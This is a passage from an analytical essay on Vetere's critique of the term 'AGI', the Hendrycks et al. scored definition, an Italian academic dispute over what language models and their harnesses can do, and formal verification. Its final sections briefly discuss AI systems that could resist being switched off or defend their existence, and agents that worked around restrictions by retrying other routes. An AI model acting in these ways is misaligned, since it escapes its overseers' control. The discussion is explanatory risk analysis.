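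Philosophers distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings, and vague, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, to the extent that it has borderline cases. Vetere's three definitions show that "AGI" is ambiguous, and his heap example shows that it would be vague even if everyone agreed on one meaning. Writers can easily fix the ambiguity by stating which definition they are using, but the vagueness is harder to fix. *Continuo e discreto nel dibattito contemporaneo sulla vaghezza* (2019) observes that people can set a boundary for a vague word wherever they like, but it will look arbitrary, because part of using such a word is tolerating small differences.

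Vetere admits that vague words can still be useful, writing that people can use a vague predicate without a natural boundary. Doctors draw the line for "obese" by convention because there is no natural one, but a patient far above it is clearly obese. Under supervaluationism, one approach to vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line. "A pocket calculator is not an AGI" is therefore true, and "This machine is an AGI" would be true of a machine that did everything any human expert can do. For systems in between, the statement may be neither true nor false, which is awkward for anyone with a contract or forecast that depends on it.

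The comparison with sand also has a weakness, because skills, unlike grains, are not interchangeable. Someone who can no longer form new memories has lost much more than someone who can no longer keep a beat. Not everyone accepts that generality is a sum of skills, either. For Spearman it was what the skills have in common, and Legg and Hutter treated intelligence as the effect of various capacities rather than any specific set of them. If generality is mainly the ability to learn unfamiliar things, no item on a list of finished skills will supply it, and Vetere's question about the last item does not arise. He could still ask how much learning ability is enough.

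### A definition with a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published almost a year before Vetere's essay, is the most direct attempt to answer a complaint like his. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the claims that companies make for language models. Marcus's involvement makes it harder to dismiss the definition as one camp's propaganda.

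They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. They selected ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total, divided these into narrower abilities, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

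| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

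Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. They warn that developers can hide such gaps. A model that cannot retain what it learns can reread an enormous amount of text each time someone uses it, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They regard these as inefficient workarounds that give an illusion of generality.

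The scores are more than a year old and do not describe today's best models. The method matters more here because it shows that "general" can have a meaning that other people can check. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of several families of AGI definitions, rates this definition highly for naming a precise reference group, the well-educated adult. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

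The definition still faces Vetere's question about which grain makes a heap, though. Pointer fluency, one of the ten subtests for speed, is a good example. It is worth 1% of the total, and its sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. If the definition is taken literally, a system that passed everything else would score 99% and would not be an AGI until it got better at drawing circles.

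Reynolds (2025) makes a different objection to the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would earn nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already recognised both problems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, note that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score. The profile is more informative than the score, but anyone who reads it has little need for the word "AGI".

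Like Vetere, they refuse to equate AGI with economic value. They argue that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

### Dangers without the word

Researchers can measure how capable AI models are becoming without deciding what counts as AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people need for various tasks, most of them in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a "time horizon" of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and a long time horizon in programming does not guarantee a long one in nursing or diplomacy.

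People who warn of catastrophe can also make their case without the word "general". The 2023 extinction statement refers to "AI" and does not mention AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, and define each by what it can do. One could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Another could carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids or financial systems. A third could do all the work of AI research and build markedly more advanced successors, without human input. Someone could argue that a system of the first kind may soon exist, that people who want to use it for mass murder may get hold of it, and that present safeguards would not reliably stop them. Each premise is open to dispute, but none contains the word "general", and Vetere gives no reason in his essay to reject any of them. "Sophisticated" and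 "markedly" are vague too, but testers can replace them with particular tasks.

Arguments about losing control of AI are harder to restate in this way. A system that people could not stop would have to cope with situations nobody had prepared it for, including attempts to switch it off. The list also includes a "self-sustaining" AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, which would take many abilities working together. Legg and Hutter had this kind of breadth in mind, so these arguments still involve a form of generality, as a matter of degree. Researchers can investigate which abilities such a system would need to overcome the defences people have, and how close existing systems are to having those abilities, without settling when a machine becomes an AGI.

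Vetere's criticism does count against the quick argument that a laboratory will soon reach AGI, that an AGI can by definition do whatever people can, and that it could therefore overpower them. If the first step defines AGI by a test score or a profit target and the second defines it as a machine that can do everything, the conclusion does not follow, because "AGI" means different things in the two steps.

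## What does Vetere think language models can do?

Although Vetere is dismissive of AGI, he writes in the same September essay that "there is little to deny" about the extraordinary performance of today's AI systems. He had argued much the same four months earlier against other Italian critics of AI, in a dispute over an open letter.

### The letter he would not sign

On 7 May, De Martin (2026) forwarded the letter to the Nexa list in a message titled *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("A realistic view of artificial intelligence"). One of the letter's promoters was Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, who had sent the list the "Stochastic Parrots" statement in 2023.

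Nardelli and the other promoters granted that the technology had produced impressive and unexpected results. But they wrote that the systems combine patterns learned from data when they seem to reason, and produce the output that statistically best fits the context when they seem to know something. In the promoters' view, the systems have no direct access to the world and cannot verify their output on their own. They asked academic computer scientists to help explain to the public "what these technologies really are, and what they are not".

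The letter had a sensible practical purpose. Andrea Bolioli thought it could keep people who know little about AI from falling in love with chatbots or becoming unable to do anything without asking one. Nardelli was especially worried about chatbots that offer psychological therapy. He wrote that a simulated hurricane does not make anyone wet, and that someone who has read every novel but never felt love or sadness understands nothing of the world. He also cited a finding by OpenAI researchers that language models will always produce some plausible falsehoods, even with perfect training data. This finding is a good reason to check what a chatbot writes, but it does not show that language models can only recombine what they have read, since people also produce plausible falsehoods.

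Vetere answered the same morning that he would "obviously" not sign. His first reason concerned the harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory, loops and checks. He wrote to De Martin that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini now differ more in their harnesses than in their base models, and that such systems have become groups of agents. He therefore wanted to reconsider the claim that these systems have no access to the world and cannot verify anything. A system that can search the web or run a program has at least some access and some means of checking.

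His second reason was that human knowledge is a social fact that passes through texts. He asked whether we know that the Earth is not flat because we have seen it or because we did the experiments. Most of us learned it from others. Vetere thought people could see this without having read Gadamer and Ricoeur, two philosophers of interpretation.

The example shows that a person can know something without direct access to it. It gives weaker support to the idea that a system with only texts can do the same, because testimony about the Earth's shape began with people who measured shadows and sailed around the Earth. People who read that testimony have also seen horizons and stood on flat ground.

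Another member, Giuseppe Attardi, the Pisa computer scientist who had rejected the pause letter in 2023, refused for different reasons. He argued that nobody knows what understanding "in the human sense" is, so it makes little sense to deny that a machine has it. He also thought the question was irrelevant, because what matters is whether the systems can do the tasks people give them. He considered explaining AI to the public too modest an aim for researchers, and wanted Europe to build a "CERN for AI", a physical research centre where scientists could pursue research that companies neglect.

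Attardi also objected that the promoters were asking a whole profession to spread one contested interpretation. Nardelli replied that he was not forcing anyone and that several dozen colleagues had signed. Vetere agreed with Attardi on this point, calling the petition an appeal to academic authority on a controversial subject. He said a survey would have been a more honest way to count opinions.

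Nardelli's side had one strong point in this exchange, which was its request for evidence. Attardi had written that many AI results could not come from reorganising information already in the data. Another member, Giacomo Tesio, asked for a couple of reproducible examples, and three days later Nardelli was still asking for the links.

### Cars, wheels and the weather in Paris

Nardelli also rejected the distinction between a model and its harness. He wrote that text-producing platforms rest on language models, so whatever they produce comes from language models, and the trimmings around them do not change their nature. Vetere replied that this was like saying cars are wheels because they move on wheels. He pointed to a leak that had exposed half a million lines of Anthropic's code for Claude, none of which were the model's internal numbers.

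He then proposed a small experiment. Asked on 8 May about the next day's weather in Paris, Claude Sonnet would answer with something like sunshine, a high of 24°C and a 20% chance of rain. "What statistics do we have about the future?" Vetere asked. He described what he thought happens in the code:

1. The software analyses the request and classifies it.
2. It picks suitable tools, in this case weather services.
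3. It extracts the details the tools need: Paris, tomorrow.
4. It calls the tools and compares their results.
5. It passes a summary to the model, with an instruction to base the answer on those data.

On this account, the model's statistics affect little more than the forecast's wording. Its accuracy depends on the weather services, which Nardelli himself presumably consults.

A list member named Silvia then asked whether the arrangement still rested on probabilities, since the platform was in effect predicting that the best continuation was the output of a weather service. In most current systems, the model requests the tool by writing a short command that the surrounding software carries out, so next-fragment prediction determines whether the system consults the weather service and for which city. The model can also misreport the data it gets back. Vetere is right that the forecast does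 not come from the model's training data, but he understates the model's role in obtaining it.

Attardi defended the systems by describing what happens inside the model. He wrote that before the network produces a word, it builds a representation of the context at many levels, including word senses, syntax and what pronouns refer to. Researchers have found some of these relations by examining the network's internal activity. If he is right, "predicting the next token" accurately describes the model's output but doesn't convey how much processing produces it.

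### The composite machine

By September Vetere had a fuller description of AI systems, which better accommodates Attardi's point. He calls an AI system a composite machine, usually with a language model as its substrate, and credits the results to the whole machine.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it with further examples and ratings, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. Developers also select data for particular purposes.

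Other parts of the system operate when someone uses it. The system can use extra computation on a hard problem, search through many possible solutions, and use verifiers to discard those that fail. It can also write in formal languages, retrieve documents, store notes in a memory, and run programs. For example, if a model writes software that fails a test, the harness running the test returns the error message, and the model revises the code. This repeats until the test passes, so the user receives a working program even though the first draft was wrong.

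Vetere writes that it matters a great deal to an engineer, but little to his argument, whether developers build this scaffolding into the training or assemble it afterwards. That is true of his argument about how many skills make a general intelligence, but the difference is important for safety. An operator can take away an outside tool that an ability depends on, but if training has put the ability into the model, anyone who copies the model gets it too.

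### Useful models and guaranteed meanings

Vetere does not think good performance settles what words mean. The "symbol grounding problem" is how symbols become connected to things. For example, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary could look up one character after another forever without learning which of them refers to rain.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things through the maps between them, to model how human knowledge relates to LLMs. They conclude that LLMs circumvent the grounding problem. A program can do so by borrowing the connections between words and the world that people had already made when they wrote its training texts.

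Vetere responded within weeks with a post titled *Modelli inutili* ("Useless models"). It begins with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and the title means that Vetere finds this one useless. Box's standard is demanding for work this abstract, because the framework would have to help someone do something, such as predict which questions a chatbot will get wrong. Vetere's later complaint to Nardelli would apply here too, since an analysis of the language model alone leaves out the weather service.

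But he did not think the grounding problem had gone away. On 10 May 2026 Vetere told the Nexa list that the letter's promoters held an old philosophical position, in which reality is the same for everyone and words only name things. He found their criticism of "stochastic parrots" philosophically naive and technically debatable, but thought it had revealed a real problem. In some uses of language, above all in law, people need a guarantee of meaning in advance, and an explanation after the fact is not enough. The parties to a contract, for example, want to know what will count as "delivery" before the lorry leaves. In Vetere's view, no level of neural performance supplies this guarantee, because performance can show that a word works without showing what justifies giving it that meaning.

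Attardi answered that technology and philosophy should stay apart, and that people should judge AI through thorough, large-scale tests. This is reasonable for most purposes, but tests yield an error rate, and a system that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about a particular contract.

### A logic puzzle for Claude

In *Confessioni neurosimboliche*, his September post, Vetere looked for such a guarantee in a simpler case. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 a puzzle about a magazine, whose rules can be written with six letters: P (the issue comes out on Friday), R (the scientific review is complete), A (all the authors have approved), D (the director has granted a waiver), C (the authors have heard about the corrections) and V (an independent reviewer is in favour). The arrow means "requires":

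- P → R and (A or D)
- A → C
- D → V

The issue came out on Friday, in keeping with the rules, but nobody had told the authors about the corrections. Which condition was met?

Claude answered correctly that the director had granted a waiver, and gave a valid argument when asked for its reasoning. Approval requires communication, and there was none, so the authors had not approved. Publication requires approval or a waiver, so there must have been a waiver. A waiver requires a favourable reviewer, so there was one, and the review must have been complete. Claude also pointed out that all the rules state necessary conditions, so one can reason backwards from the publication. A favourable reviewer alone would not have guaranteed a waiver.

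Vetere then asked Claude which tools it had used. Claude replied that it had used none: no web search, code or logic solver. The model solved the puzzle without help, which counts against the view that all the ability lies in the harness.

It also shows why a correct answer is not a guarantee. Claude's account of its reasoning is another text produced on request. The text proves that the answer can be validly derived, but it is little evidence that the network derived it that way. A reader can check six letters in a minute, but not a regulation with 400 clauses. Vetere concludes that to provide formal guarantees, a model must stop being opaque and express itself in symbols.

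Once the rules are in symbols, a separate program can check whether the waiver follows. It adds "no waiver" to the rules and facts, then tries all 64 combinations of true and false for the six letters. No combination makes all the rules and statements true, so the waiver follows with certainty.

Logic can guarantee only the step from formulas to conclusion. Someone still has to translate the Italian into formulas, and lawyers often disagree about that step. Vetere's puzzle happens to illustrate the problem. On his blog, the phrase "at least one of the following conditions" comes before a list of three items, two of which are the rules about communication and the reviewer. Read literally, this means the issue could come out if any one of the three held. The rule that approval requires communication holds even when nobody has approved anything, so the waiver would no longer follow, and a solver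 working from the literal version would correctly report that it was unproven. Claude chose the reading that Vetere obviously intended.

### A proof that a program can check

Mathematics is the best case for Vetere's conclusion, because mathematicians have already agreed on exact definitions. On 5 December, Amalfi (2026) wrote in *La bomba matematica di Claude e le guerre della memoria* about six papers in which OpenAI concludes that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional shape that can be continuously deformed into a sphere can also be smoothly deformed into one. According to the papers, infinitely many "exotic" spheres are counterexamples.

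The papers include a version in Lean 4, a formal language for mathematics. A proof in Lean must reduce every step to definitions, axioms and earlier results, and a small program checks each step. As with the magazine, finding the argument and checking it are separate jobs, but this argument is far too hard for most readers to check by eye. The check does not depend on the author's reputation or on the author being human. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture.

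This is also the sort of reproducible example that Tesio had asked for in May. If the proof only reorganises information because any theorem is implicit in the axioms, then the same is true of every proof by a human mathematician, and the letter's description does not distinguish machines from people.

A proof can be certain without helping anyone understand why the result holds. In June, Bucci (2026) discussed a proof by the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi about jamming, the process in which loose particles lock into a rigid mass. They had used Claude to complete the proof, which had been open for years. Bucci's article is titled *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona* ("AI proves a theorem. But it is the mathematician who explains why it works").

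### Does a dangerous machine have to resemble a person?

Throughout his post about the puzzle, Vetere jokingly treats Claude as a person. He calls it "Iddu", Sicilian for "him", and captions a picture of it in his living room by saying that Iddu has signed the privacy form. His book *Incontri ravvicinati* discusses the same habit more seriously, in a passage that De Biase quotes.

The book opens with Don Siegel's film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, released in 1956, the year AI began as a field. In the film, aliens replace people with perfect copies while they sleep. Vetere compares these aliens to Senator McCarthy's image of communists as impersonal, unfeeling and directed by remote, dark forces. Many more films about aliens followed, and in some the aliens were robots with AI. On this account, the hostile machine of popular imagination began as a portrait of a human enemy, and anyone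 who imagines an AI that resents people may have got the idea from films.

That is a fair warning about the imagery, but many of the dangers that developers test for, such as people using a model to make weapons, do not depend on the model having a personality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model Vetere questioned, came out six days before his post. Anthropic treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones. It also tested the model's hacking skills and whether it could replace the company's own researchers, which it was far from doing. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

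Anthropic separately assesses misalignment, the risk that a system acts against its developers' intentions, and rated the risk of catastrophe from it as low. A system can act against those intentions without having desires or feelings, though words such as "wants" and "tries" are harder to avoid in describing this risk. A chess program closes off its opponent's escape routes without any hostility. An agent that works around a restriction, as several did in 2026, needs only a loop that checks whether the task is complete and, if not, attempts another route. Vetere's own account of the harness includes such loops, so he can reject the personlike machine of the films and still have described a machine that could do harm on its own.

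Treating machines as persons can also make people feel too safe. A polite chatbot may seem trustworthy for the same reasons a polite colleague does, and a user who thinks of it as a friend may give it passwords they would never give a stranger.
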